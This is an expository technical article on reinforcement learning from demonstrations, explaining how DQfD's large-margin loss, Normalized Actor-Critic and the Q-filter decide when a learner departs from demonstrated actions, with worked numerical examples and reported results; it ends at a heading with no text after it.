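# Overriding demonstrator actions with the learner's own value estimates

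## Learning from rewards and demonstrations together

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. In imitation learning, the program learns to copy recorded demonstrations of the task by a person or another program. Many systems, especially in robotics, use both. The learner's own estimate of future reward may then favour an action other than the demonstrated one, and some learners follow the estimate instead of the demonstration. This can let a learner surpass a flawed demonstrator, but a learner with a poor estimate can discard good demonstrations.

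In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm, the running example here, to push, slide, lift and stack objects on a table. A person recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality, but occasionally dropped blocks while stacking. In the sliding task, where the arm must hit a puck so that it stops at a target out of reach, only 7 of the 100 recordings succeeded.

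### The decision process

Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. At each time step, of which there are fifty a second here, the arm is in a state s (the positions of the relevant objects) and takes an action a. For this arm, an action is four numbers, three for where the gripper should go and one for how far apart its fingers should be. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward r. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

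In the lifting task, the reward is 0 when the block is within 5 cm of its target and −1 otherwise. This reward is sparse, meaning that it is the same almost everywhere and doesn't show whether the arm is making progress. A shaped reward rises as the arm gets closer to success, but it is easy to get wrong. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (2017), Vecerik, Hester and colleagues rewarded an arm simply for bringing a plug near its goal inside a socket. The arm settled on a spot outside the socket and never explored the opening.

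The policy, written π, is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.98 for this arm, so a reward fifty steps away counts about 36% as much as an immediate one. If the arm receives ten penalties and then holds the block at its target, the return is about −9.1. If it never gets there, the return approaches −50.

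The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the actions the policy would take in that state. The arm's policy always picks a single action, π(s), so the advantage of a demonstrated action is Q(s, demonstrated action) − Q(s, π(s)). A learner that decides whether to override a demonstrator checks, in some form, the sign of that difference.

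### How the critic and the actor learn

Nobody can read off the true Q-function, so the learner trains a neural network to estimate it. This network is the critic. A second network, the actor, holds the policy. Nair and colleagues used a method for training the pair that Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*. It stores each step of experience as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and for each record it computes a target for the critic:

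y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Suppose the critic's estimate for closing the fingers around the block is −30. The step brings a reward of −1, and the critic's estimate for the policy's action in the next state is −20. The target is then −1 + 0.98 × (−20) = −20.6. Training moves the first estimate towards the target, and a correction of one tenth of the gap would change it from −30 to −29.06. In a neural network, this correction also changes the estimates for other states and actions, because they share the network's weights.

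The −20 in that sum is one of the critic's own estimates. Training an estimate on targets that contain other estimates is called bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn from a single step without waiting for the episode to end, but errors in one state's estimate can spread to the estimates for other states. Lillicrap and colleagues computed targets from slowly changing copies of both networks, because learning without them was very poor in many environments. The alternative is the Monte Carlo return, the discounted reward actually collected up to the end of the episode. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Monte Carlo targets are unbiased but noisy, and bootstrapping reduces the noise but introduces some bias.

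Suppose a recorded demonstration reached the target after eleven penalties, for a return of about −10. The critic's target of −20.6 is much lower, but part of that gap may not be an error. The recorded return assumes that the demonstrator keeps acting, whereas the Q-function assumes that the learner, who may be less skilled, takes over at the next step.

Each update adjusts the actor's weights so that its action in a given state shifts slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. If the actor would leave the fingers 4 cm apart and the estimate rises as they close, the updated actor closes them slightly further. The reward does not enter this update directly, so if the critic's estimate slopes the wrong way, the update shifts the action in the wrong direction even when the reward is clear.

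### Where the demonstrations go

The records sit in a replay buffer, and training draws random batches from it. These methods can learn from actions chosen by others, including humans, so demonstrations can go into a buffer too. Vecerik and colleagues loaded theirs into the ordinary replay buffer before training and never deleted them. Nair and colleagues kept a separate demonstration buffer and drew 128 records from it for every 1,024 of the arm's own. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) made the proportion of demonstrations an explicit setting, the "demo ratio". Mixing remains current practice. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source robotics library, reports that mixed buffers, combined with learned reward classifiers and timely human interventions, can bring real robots to near-perfect success on hard manipulation tasks in one to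 two hours.

A demonstration in a buffer informs the critic, but it does not instruct the actor to copy anything. Behaviour cloning does. It is supervised training that reduces the distance between the actor's action and the demonstrated one:

L = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Cloning can be used alone or, as Nair and colleagues used it, as a term alongside the reinforcement learning update. At each demonstrated state, their training pushed the robot arm towards both the action the critic rated highest and the action the human took. Without the cloning term, the arm took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never learned to build taller stacks, even though the demonstrations were still in the buffer.

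### Why neither source is enough

Random exploration rarely finds a sparse reward. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues illustrated this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) with a task in which a learner must flip n bits, one at a time, to match a target pattern. There are 2ⁿ patterns, and the learner receives −1 for every step that doesn't reach the target. A standard deep Q-learning program solved the task only up to 13 bits. Their method treats a failed episode as a successful attempt to reach the state where it ended, which raised the limit to 50 bits.

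Even that remedy is not enough for the arm, which must grasp a block before lifting it and almost never does so through random movements. In the comparison by Nair and colleagues, hindsight replay without demonstrations never solved the lifting task. A few recordings make a large difference because they give the critic examples of states close to the reward. Vecerik and colleagues found that a simulated arm could learn to insert a clip from one demonstration, even though it contained only one rewarded step.

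Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, describe the demonstrations as an upper bound on the performance of a policy trained by cloning alone. In practice the policy often performs worse than the demonstrations, because small errors carry it into states that the demonstrator never visited. There it has no actions to copy, and its errors compound.

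*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured such a ceiling on a simulated humanoid robot that walks up to a bowl and picks it up. Success rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, and stayed at 67% with 150,000. Reinforcement learning on a single success-or-failure reward then raised it to 83%. The same training peaked at 42% when it started from the policy cloned from 5,000 demonstrations, so the reward was of little use without a good starting policy. The ceiling came largely from information that the scripted demonstrator had and the robot lacked, more than from bad demonstrations. The method also compared repeated attempts from the same starting point instead of using a critic, so the result supports learning from reward after cloning but doesn't show whether value estimates are reliable.

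The arm shows the benefit of combining rewards and demonstrations most clearly. Cloning alone stacked two blocks in 65% of attempts and three blocks in 1%, and reinforcement learning without demonstrations scored 0% on both tasks. The combined method reached 99% on both, though in simulation and with few training runs per result. Combining the two can also improve on the demonstrations themselves. The arms trained by Vecerik and colleagues usually finished in a quarter to half as many steps as the human had needed.

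If the cloning term stays in the actor's loss throughout training, it keeps the actor close to the demonstrator's actions, including the mistakes. To outperform the demonstrator, the learner must stop copying in some states, and the critic's value estimates are the obvious way to choose which ones.

### Right and wrong overrides

At a given state in a demonstration, the critic rates either the demonstrated action or the learner's own action higher. One of the two is actually better, meaning that the learner would collect a higher return by taking that action and then following its own policy. Combining the critic's rating with the true ranking gives four cases.

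| | Demonstrated action is in fact better | Learner's action is in fact better |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic rates the demonstrated action higher** | Correct imitation | Wrongful imitation |
| **Critic rates the learner's action higher** | Wrongful override | Correct override |

Suppose the gripper is just above the block. The demonstrator lowers it further before closing the fingers, which has a true value of −12. The learner would close them at once and miss, which has a true value of −40. If the critic estimates −35 for the demonstrator's action and −25 for the learner's, the learner abandons a good demonstration, which is a wrongful override. If the estimates are −30 and −48, the learner correctly keeps the demonstrator's action, because the ranking is right even though both estimates are well off. When the critic ranks the actions wrongly, the learner loses the difference between their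 true values at that state, here 28, so confusing two actions of nearly equal value does little harm.

Wrongful imitation is the opposite failure. It occurs when the learner has found a direct path but the critic still assigns a higher value to the demonstrator's needless detour. The learner keeps wasting time, but it repeats something a person has done, whereas a wrongful override can send the arm somewhere no demonstration covers. A learner that is still practising may discover that mistake by trying the action, but one that learns only from recordings cannot.

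The best action in a given state can also change during training. A delicate grasp may be worthless to a learner that will fail at the next move, but it may be the best available action once the learner can make that move reliably.

Relying on the critic is most dangerous early in training. Nair and colleagues trained the actor by cloning demonstrations, then switched to reinforcement learning. Updates from the untrained critic destroyed the actor's cloned skill within the first epoch (one round of training). *AW-Opt* (2021) describes a similar collapse in a policy that began with a success rate of around 4%, and suggests that failed attempts overwhelmed the successful demonstrations before the critic became useful. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) reports worse results when the critic decided which actions to copy, and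 gives the critic's early misjudgements as one of two possible reasons. These are proposed explanations, not counts of how often the critic wrongly overrode the demonstrator.

### Two ways for a value estimate to be wrong

The errors discussed so far are the critic's misestimates of the reward it was given. In principle, these can be measured by running the policy and comparing the predicted return with the return it collects. Lillicrap and colleagues did this and found that the estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, although the policies could still be good. Another method is to train several critics separately, as an ensemble, and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Some systems train only two critics and use the lower estimate. *ReF-HIL* (2026) does this for real robots that learn from humans, without assuming that the human's actions are optimal.

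A critic's estimates can also be accurate for a reward that omits something important. The arm's reward depends only on the block's position. If the demonstrator sets blocks down gently and the learner finds that slamming them is quicker, a perfect critic will rate slamming higher. Demonstrations often contain unstated knowledge of this kind; *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The problem arises in practice. *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL* (2026) trains a robot on a sparse reward with a penalty for crashing, and warns that policies trained on such objectives push the machine to its physical limits, so its developers must take separate steps to keep its behaviour safe.

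More experience and better training can correct a misestimate, but they do not fix an omission in the reward. They may even worsen the behavior, because a more accurate critic will find the high-reward shortcut more reliably. An ensemble does not help with an omission either, since critics trained on the same incomplete reward can all assign the shortcut a high value. Slamming the block is a correct override under the reward as written. It is wrongful only when judged against what the designers wanted, which the four-case table does not record.

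### Where an override can take place

A learning system can override the demonstrator at several points. A margin term in the critic's loss can hold the value of the demonstrated action above the alternatives, so that the learner departs from the demonstrator only where evidence from the reward outweighs that term. In the actor's loss, a rule such as the Q-filter can switch off cloning wherever the critic gives a higher value to the actor's own action. A schedule can shrink the weight on cloning as training goes on, which frees the learner everywhere at once, regardless of whether a particular demonstration was good. *SCAPE* (2021) objects that it is unclear how fast the weight should fall, and that the learner can still pick up bad habits. The system can also use the critic to choose between an imitator's action and the learner's at the moment of acting.

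## The large-margin loss in deep Q-learning from demonstrations

The large-margin loss trains the critic to assign higher values to the demonstrator's actions than to other actions. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, used it to train programs to play Atari video games with a few recordings of a human player. Later papers often treat their method, DQfD, as the baseline to improve on.

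An Atari program chooses among 18 joystick actions, whereas each action of the robot arm consists of four continuous numbers. With only 18 actions, one network can output a value for every action at once, and the policy takes the action with the highest value, so there is no separate actor to train. The learner overrides the demonstrator whenever another action has a higher value than the demonstrated one.

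### Training in two phases

DQfD begins with 750,000 training updates on the demonstrations alone, before the program has played a single game. Each update draws a batch of records and reduces the sum of four losses:

J(Q) = J_DQ(Q) + λ₁J_n(Q) + λ₂J_E(Q) + λ₃J_L2(Q)

J_DQ is the squared gap between the critic's estimate and a bootstrapped target one step ahead. It uses double Q-learning, in which the current network picks the best action in the next state and an older copy estimates that action's value. This reduces the upward bias that comes from taking the highest of several noisy estimates. J_n is similar, but its target adds up ten recorded rewards before adding an estimate, so a later reward affects the values of earlier states sooner. J_E is the large-margin loss. J_L2 penalises large network weights, because a network can easily overfit such a small set of recordings. The coefficients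 λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, and λ₃ is 0.00001.

The program then starts to play, with a 1% chance of a random action at each step. Its own records go into the same replay buffer as the demonstrations. Once the buffer is full, new records overwrite the program's oldest ones but never the demonstrations. All four losses continue to apply to the demonstrations, but the margin loss never applies to the program's own records.

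Prioritised replay sets how often each record comes up in training. A record's priority is the size of its last prediction error plus a constant, and its chance of selection is proportional to that priority raised to the power 0.4. The constant is 1 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the program's own records. A demonstration therefore comes up about 16 times as often as one of the program's own records when both errors are 0, but only about 1.3 times as often when both are 1. As a result, the share of demonstrations adjusts during training. In most games it settled near a constant level, but in the hardest ones, such as Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, it rose as the program reached new screens.

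### Why Q-learning alone fails on demonstrations

Suppose the player in the recordings always moves left at a certain ledge. The network also outputs a value for jumping there, but no record contains the jump, so this value is more or less arbitrary. Hester and colleagues call such values ungrounded. Say the value is 5, the highest at the ledge, when jumping is really worth 0. The target for the step before the ledge uses the highest value at the ledge, so it becomes r + 0.99 × 5. Training raises the estimate for that step towards this false target, and then raises the estimates for the steps before it. The program cannot correct the error by trying the jump until pre-training ends and it starts to play.

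Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) describe a related problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*. Q-learning on good demonstrations raises the value of the demonstrated action, but nothing in the data lowers the values of the others, so the network can't learn whether only that action is good or every action in that state is. In their driving experiments, Q-learning failed completely when trained only on demonstrations. Conservative Q-learning, a later method for fixed datasets, addresses the same weakness by lowering the values of actions not in the data.

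DQfD uses the margin loss to tie the values of unseen actions to the value of the demonstrated one. The margin loss would not be enough by itself, because it compares actions within one state and does not constrain how the values of consecutive states relate. A network trained on it alone would have no usable estimate of future reward when play began.

### The loss and the values it moves

For a state s in which the demonstrator took action a_E, the large-margin loss is

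J_E(Q) = max over a of [Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)] − Q(s,a_E)

The function l is 0 for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for every other action. The loss is therefore zero only when the demonstrated action's value is at least 0.8 above the value of every other action.

Suppose the critic gives the demonstrated action a value of 1.0 and a rival action 1.5. With a margin of 0.8 added, the rival scores 2.3, so the loss is 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3. To reduce it, training raises the demonstrated action's value and lowers the rival's, pushing equally on both. A third action with a value of 0.4 would also violate the margin, since 0.4 + 0.8 is more than 1.0, but the maximum selects only the action with the highest score. The loss therefore doesn't affect the third action while the rival's value is higher, except through the network's shared weights.

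The loss comes from *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2014), which used a fixed set of demonstrations and a separate fixed set of recorded steps. Its method fits a value function by minimising the gap between each estimate and its bootstrapped target, with the demonstrations as constraints. In a second paper, *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, the same researchers instead extended a large-margin classifier, which predicts the demonstrator's action. Hester and colleagues credit that paper with showing that a loss linking the values of successive states improves imitation even without rewards. They added the pre-training phase, the deep network and a buffer that grows as the learner plays.

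### What it takes to override the demonstrator

The formula for J_E contains no reward term, so the loss is the same whether the recorded action won or lost the game, and whether the demonstration came from the player's best episode or worst. The loss also still applies when the critic assigns the demonstrated action a low value, because it corrects low estimates. An override can happen only if the reward-driven losses outweigh J_E.

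The size of the push is constant. Whether the demonstrated action falls short of the margin by 0.1 or by 5, the loss pulls with the same force, whereas the pull of a squared prediction error grows with the error. A simplified case shows where the two balance. Take a table with one state and two actions, with equally many records of each, and suppose the rewards support a value of y_E for the demonstrated action and y_R for the rival. As long as the values breach the margin, the total loss is

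(Q_E − y_E)² + (Q_R − y_R)² + (Q_R + 0.8 − Q_E)

This is smallest at Q_E = y_E + 0.5 and Q_R = y_R − 0.5. The rival therefore gets the higher value only if the rewards put it more than 1 ahead of the demonstrated action. This threshold is 1 because the margin loss has a weight of 1. The margin of 0.8 affects only when the margin loss stops pushing the two values apart. With many more records of the rival, the threshold falls towards 0.5. The real method has a second Q-learning loss and a network with shared weights, so its threshold will differ, but the margin loss still works against the rewards in the same way.

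This bar protects good and bad demonstrations equally. If the critic overrates a rival action by 0.3, the push absorbs the error and prevents a wrongful override. But a rival that really is better by 0.3 also loses, which results in wrongful imitation. The push also distorts the critic. In the table, the demonstrated action ends up 0.5 above the value the rewards support, and bootstrapping passes this excess on to earlier states. The critic's values in DQfD therefore reflect both estimated reward and what the demonstrator did.

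Whether a bar of 1 is high depends on the scale of the rewards. Hester and colleagues converted each game reward r to log(1 + |r|), keeping its sign, so 10 points count as about 2.4 and 25,000 points as about 10.1. A rival action that soon leads to one extra reward of 10 points would clear the bar easily. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019) notes that the right margin depends mostly on the magnitude of the Q-values, and uses 0.1 for rewards between 0 and 1. Its method reverses the loss, pushing the values of forbidden actions below those of valid ones. This is safer than assuming, without a guarantee, that the demonstrator chose best, because a forbidden action leaves the learner where it was and so can never be the best choice.

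### The Atari results

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 randomly selected Atari games. A human played each game between three and twelve times, which gave between 5,574 and 75,472 recorded steps per game. They compared DQfD with a similar deep Q-learning program that had no demonstrations, and with a network that only imitated the player. They ran each method four times per game.

The demonstrations helped most at the start. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than the program without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games, and that program needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also began with better scores than imitation alone in 31 games. Its results on 11 games were the best published for any deep reinforcement learning method at the time.

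The researchers removed the margin loss and the ten-step loss one at a time. Without the margin loss, the program's scores started much lower and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss hurt the early scores almost as much. DQfD also beat three earlier ways of using demonstrations in deep Q-learning. The two that only put demonstrations into the replay buffer did much worse than the one that added a supervised loss.

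These comparisons cover only two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert, and in both the human's worst episode was far better than anything DQfD achieved. Copying such a player is nearly always right, so the tests support using the margin loss with a strong demonstrator but don't show how much it hurts performance with a weak one.

### Does the margin prevent improvement?

Che, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations*, object that methods like DQfD often have difficulty outperforming the expert. In their test, DQfD failed badly when the demonstration led to a penalty. A stronger version of the objection is that the margin makes it impossible to improve on the expert.

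The Atari results refute the stronger version. Hester and colleagues report that DQfD beat the best human episode in 14 of the 42 games, while imitation alone did so in none. In their table of average scores, however, one of the 14, Amidar, is slightly below the best human episode (2,325 against 2,341). The table below shows a few games with contrasting results.

| Game | Best human episode | DQfD | Deep Q-learning without demonstrations |
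|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 |
| James Bond | 650 | 2,095 | 640 |
| Breakout | 79 | 308 | 275 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 |
| Q-Bert | 99,450 | 21,793 | 20,694 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 |

However, in 11 of the 14 games, the program without demonstrations also beat the best human episode. Typical examples are Road Runner, where learners usually find a way to exploit the scoring, and Breakout. Those 11 games show that the margin did not block learning from reward, but they don't show that the demonstrations raised the final level of play. Hero and James Bond are better evidence that they did, because only the combination of demonstrations and reward beat the human in those games.

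By the end of training, the program without demonstrations had the higher score in 22 of the 42 games, often by a small amount. The starkest case is Video Pinball, where DQfD scored between the human's worst and best episodes and the program without demonstrations scored five times as much as DQfD. This would be expected if the margin held the learner to mediocre play. But DQfD also differs in its pre-training, permanent store of demonstrations and penalty on large weights, and nobody removed these one by one on this game.

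Gao and colleagues give a cleaner example, using a table of values instead of a network. In their small maze, two paths lead to a goal worth a reward of 1, and the demonstrations took the longer one. Once it could explore, their own method found the shorter path, but DQfD stayed on the longer one. They attribute this to the imitation loss, which is plausible given the size of the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, saving ten steps on the way to a reward of 1 is worth less than 0.1, far below the threshold in the simplified case above. In Breakout, by contrast, a better move can be worth several bricks. The margin probably allows large improvements on the demonstrator and blocks small ones, and in some tasks all the available improvements are small.

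The choice of demonstrated states also matters. In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018) kept the margin at 0.8 and deliberately used imperfect demonstrators, programs saved partway through their training. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the demonstrator averaged 155 points against a target of 200. The median DQfD run needed the entire training budget of 500,000 steps, while the same kind of network without demonstrations reached the target in 260,000. With a perfect demonstrator, DQfD learned the task quickly.

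Chen and colleagues' method uses the same margin loss, but it collects demonstrations during training, and only in states where the learner is uncertain. With the same imperfect demonstrator, it reached the target in 205,000 steps, so the margin loss alone was not enough to cause the failure. Applying the loss to whole recorded episodes, including states where the learner needed no help, seems to have been part of the problem. Imperfect demonstrations do not always slow learning, since DQfD was faster than learning without demonstrations on two easier tasks, Acrobot and Mountain Car, when both used this kind of network.

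### Normalized Actor-Critic: dropping the margin

Gao and colleagues removed the imitation loss altogether. Their method, Normalized Actor-Critic, uses the same reward-based update on demonstrations and on the learner's own experience. It still keeps the values of unseen actions from drifting upwards, by making the actions in a state compete.

The method derives both a state value and a policy from the Q-function:

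V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

The sum runs over all actions. V(s) is a smooth version of the highest Q-value in the state, and the policy favours actions with higher values without always choosing the top one. The constant α, which was 0.1 in the experiments, sets how evenly the policy spreads its choices. For each record, the method computes a target Q̂ = r + γV(s′). Ordinary "soft" Q-learning, which uses the same smooth value, would then change the network's weights θ against the gradient

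∇Q(s,a) × (Q(s,a) − Q̂)

Normalized Actor-Critic uses this instead:

(∇Q(s,a) − ∇V(s)) × (Q(s,a) − Q̂)

Suppose two actions both have a value of 1.0, so the policy picks each half the time, and a demonstration of one of them yields a target of 1.5. In a table of values, soft Q-learning would raise the demonstrated action's value and leave the other's unchanged. With the extra term −∇V(s), the demonstrated action's value rises by 0.25 times the learning rate, and the other's falls by the same amount. A second part of the update keeps V(s) in line with the rewards.

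If the demonstrated action went badly and the target is 0.5, every update reverses sign, so the demonstrated action's value falls and its rival's rises. The margin loss would have pushed the demonstrated action's value up in both cases. The Normalized Actor-Critic update also shrinks as the estimate approaches its target, so a better action has no fixed margin to overcome.

Strictly, this type of update assumes that the learner's own policy chose the actions. The usual correction weights each demonstrated action by how likely the current policy is to take it. Gao and colleagues found that this correction consistently made the results worse, so they left it out, which makes their final method an approximation.

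Most of the tests used Torcs, a car-racing game in which the program sees a small greyscale image and picks one of nine actions five times a second. The reward increases with speed along the lane, with a penalty of 10 when the car is damaged. A trained program supplied 300,000 recorded steps. Normalized Actor-Critic learned more from these recordings than DQfD did, and it reached its peak performance sooner once it could drive for itself. It also did better than DQfD in a driving task in Grand Theft Auto V. With only 10,000 recorded steps, about half an hour of driving, it performed about as well as the imitation methods.

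To test the effect of bad demonstrations, Gao and colleagues replaced 30%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrator's actions with the action that the trained program rated lowest. The car took these actions during the drive, so they also affected the situations that followed. At all three levels, pure imitation degraded most, DQfD degraded heavily but less, and Normalized Actor-Critic held up well. The results appear as learning curves, which make the ranking clear but the size of the gaps hard to state.

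They also asked three non-expert players to drive for three hours each, which produced about 150,000 steps. DQfD did better at first with these recordings, but Normalized Actor-Critic soon overtook it. This is what one would expect if copying helps the learner early in training and later holds it back.

The corruption test suits a method that learns from reward. Steering off the road lowers the score almost at once, so the recordings contain evidence against the bad actions. If the only reward came at the end of the race, the method would have to rely much more on its own estimates of later states. An estimate that was too low could then lead it to reject a good demonstration, with no margin to counteract the error. The comparison with DQfD also does not isolate the effect of the margin, because Normalized Actor-Critic stops training on the demonstrations once it begins to drive.

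Another test replaced the reward with the square of the car's speed, regardless of direction. DQfD got much worse, and Normalized Actor-Critic remained the best. Squared speeds cover a large numerical range, so a margin suited to small values may have been too weak to keep the values of unseen actions below those of demonstrated ones. In the maze, the same loss was apparently too strong. A fixed margin has to match the scale of the rewards, so the designer has to tune it for each task.

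### Later versions of the loss

Researchers have since changed the loss in several ways. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a strict version for tasks with many possible actions, which averages the breaches over every action that breaches the margin. In the earlier example, with values of 1.0, 1.5 and 0.4, the breaches are 1.3 and 0.2, so the strict loss is 0.75, and it lowers the values of both other actions at once. This version considerably outperformed DQfD on many block-building tasks with sparse rewards. It makes the learner copy the demonstrator more thoroughly and, like the original, does not account for whether the demonstrated action was good.

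Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive action supervision in reinforcement learning from real-world multi-agent demonstrations*, replaced the margin with a cross-entropy loss. They convert the Q-values into probabilities and train the network to give the demonstrated action a high one. If the demonstrated action has a value of 1.0 and the only alternative has 1.5, the demonstrated action's probability is about 38%. The cross-entropy loss keeps pushing this probability up, though more weakly as it rises, whereas the margin loss is zero once the demonstrated action leads by 0.8. Hester and colleagues had found a cross-entropy version worse than the margin on their two test games. Fujii and colleagues, however, were simulating professional footballers and wanted the program to reproduce the players' behaviour as well as score.

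The loss needs a list of actions to compare, which a robot with continuous movements doesn't have. *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (Seo, Uruç and James, 2024) creates one by dividing the range of each movement into intervals. The critic picks the interval with the highest value, divides it and repeats. With five intervals and three rounds, a command between −1 and 1 is narrowed to an interval 0.016 wide. The critic can then choose continuous movements without an actor, and a loss on the demonstrated intervals can train it to imitate. *Coarse-to-fine Q-Network with Action Sequence for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the method to sequences of actions.

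*BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this extended method on a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid robot does household tasks. People recorded 60 successful demonstrations of each task in virtual reality. On the nine main tasks, the method succeeded in 50% of attempts on average, compared with 68% for ACT, a pure imitation method. On the other eleven, it beat ACT on four, such as moving a saucepan to the hob (32% against 19%), but was far behind on some, such as opening a wall cupboard (7% against 87%). The two methods differ in too many ways for these scores to isolate the effect of any one loss. Because every recording is a success, no learner could beat the demonstrators' success rate, and the benchmark mainly measures how close each method comes to it.

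In tests by Zhang and colleagues, each training batch for this method combined 256 demonstration records with 256 records from the ordinary replay buffer. The learner's own successful episodes can also enter the demonstration buffer, so a better action it finds by chance can later serve as a demonstration alongside the human's.

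## The Q-filter for behaviour cloning

The large-margin loss works on the critic's values, so it suits a program that picks the highest-valued action from a list. The robot arm has a separate actor, which learns to imitate the demonstrator through the cloning loss. Nair and colleagues introduced the Q-filter to keep that loss from tying the actor to the demonstrator's mistakes. The filter applies the cloning loss only in states where the critic gives the demonstrated action a higher value than the actor's own.

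### The rule

The arm's own records and the demonstrations both train the critic and the actor, but only the demonstrations carry a cloning loss:

L = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² × 1[Q(sᵢ,aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ,π(sᵢ))]

The last factor is an indicator. It equals 1 when the inequality in brackets holds (the filter is open) and 0 when it does not (the filter is closed). The actor's weights then change in the direction

λ₁∇J − λ₂∇L

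where J is the critic's average estimate for the actor's actions. The first term raises that estimate, and the second brings the actor closer to the demonstrated actions that passed the filter.

The filter repeats the comparison every time a record comes up in training. A demonstration can therefore guide an actor that still performs poorly and stop influencing it once the actor has found something better, without anyone setting a schedule or labelling the recordings as good or bad. But the filter relies on the critic's estimates from the first update, when they are close to arbitrary. Unlike the large-margin loss, it does not raise the value of the demonstrated action while the critic is still learning.

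### One state with the filter open and closed

Suppose the gripper is a few centimetres above the block in a recorded state. The demonstrator lowered it by 4 cm, which was the right action, but the actor would lower it by only 1 cm.

In the first case, the critic estimates −18 for the demonstrated action and −22 for the actor's. Because the demonstrated action has the higher estimate, the filter applies the cloning loss, which moves the actor's action towards 4 cm. The critic's estimate probably also rises as the gripper goes lower, so both terms move the action in the same direction. After the update, the actor might lower the gripper by 1.2 cm.

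In the second case, the critic wrongly estimates −27 for the demonstrated action and still −22 for the actor's. The filter closes, so the 3 cm gap no longer contributes to the loss. The other term still moves the actor's action in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate, which is now probably upwards, and after the update the actor might lower the gripper by only 0.9 cm. The next time this record comes up, the actor's action will score slightly better than −22, which widens the difference that keeps the filter closed.

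The same error has acted twice. It removed the pull towards the good action, and it pushed the actor away from that action.

Nair and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.001 and λ₂ to 1/128. If one unit of movement is 5 cm, the furthest the gripper can move in a step, the demonstration's pull in this example is over a thousand times as strong as the critic's push at the same record. The actor therefore mostly copies the demonstration while the filter is open. Once the filter closes, only the critic's push remains, and the arm's own records of similar states add to it because they never have a cloning loss.

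The filter can also be open when the critic pushes the actor away from the demonstrator's action. The filter compares the critic's estimates at two points, while the actor follows the slope at one, so this can happen if the estimates dip between 1 cm and 4 cm. With these weights, the cloning term would outweigh the critic's push.

The filter can reject a demonstrated action and later accept it again. The demonstration stays in the buffer and keeps training the critic, so the critic's estimate of that action can recover as the reward at the end of the recording affects the values of earlier states. The arm can also try the actor's own action, and a poor result can lower the critic's estimate of it. The harm from a wrongful override therefore depends on how quickly the critic's error is corrected and how far the actor has moved from the demonstrated action by then.

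### Stacking blocks

The main test was stacking a tower of up to six blocks. The first block was already in place, so stacking N blocks took N − 1 pick-and-place movements, and the arm had 50 steps, or one second, for each. The 100 demonstrations showed the six-block task, and the shorter tasks used parts of them. The researchers discarded more than half of their recordings because the tower fell when the demonstrator let go of a block, and the demonstrations they kept were still imperfect.

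The researchers used two rewards. The sparse reward was given only when every block was in place. The "step" reward, used for the taller towers, rose by 1 for each block at its target. In a variant with resets, some training episodes started from a state in the middle of a demonstration, which is possible in simulation but rarely on a real robot.

| Blocks, reward | Q-filter method | Q-filter method with resets | Cloning alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
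|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| 3, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 4, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – | – |
| 4, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, step | 49% | 50% | – | – | – |
| 6, step | 4% | 32% | – | – | – |

The researchers tried many network sizes and learning rates for cloning and reported the best result, so the comparison was fair to it. The last column shows that reinforcement learning after cloning brought no improvement, because the cloned actor's performance collapsed when it was updated using an untrained critic.

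The results for taller towers are much less certain. Each method had five runs on three blocks, two on four and five blocks, and one on six, where the success rates were 4% and 32%. The figures are medians of each run's best success rate, so a run that peaked and then got worse still scores well.

On the simpler tasks, the method converged four times as fast as hindsight replay without demonstrations when pushing a block, and twice as fast when sliding a puck. Most of the sliding demonstrations failed, but the speed-up is not evidence that the filter removed them. Hindsight replay treats a failed attempt as a success at a different target, so these recordings were still useful examples of how to hit a puck.

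### What happened without the filter

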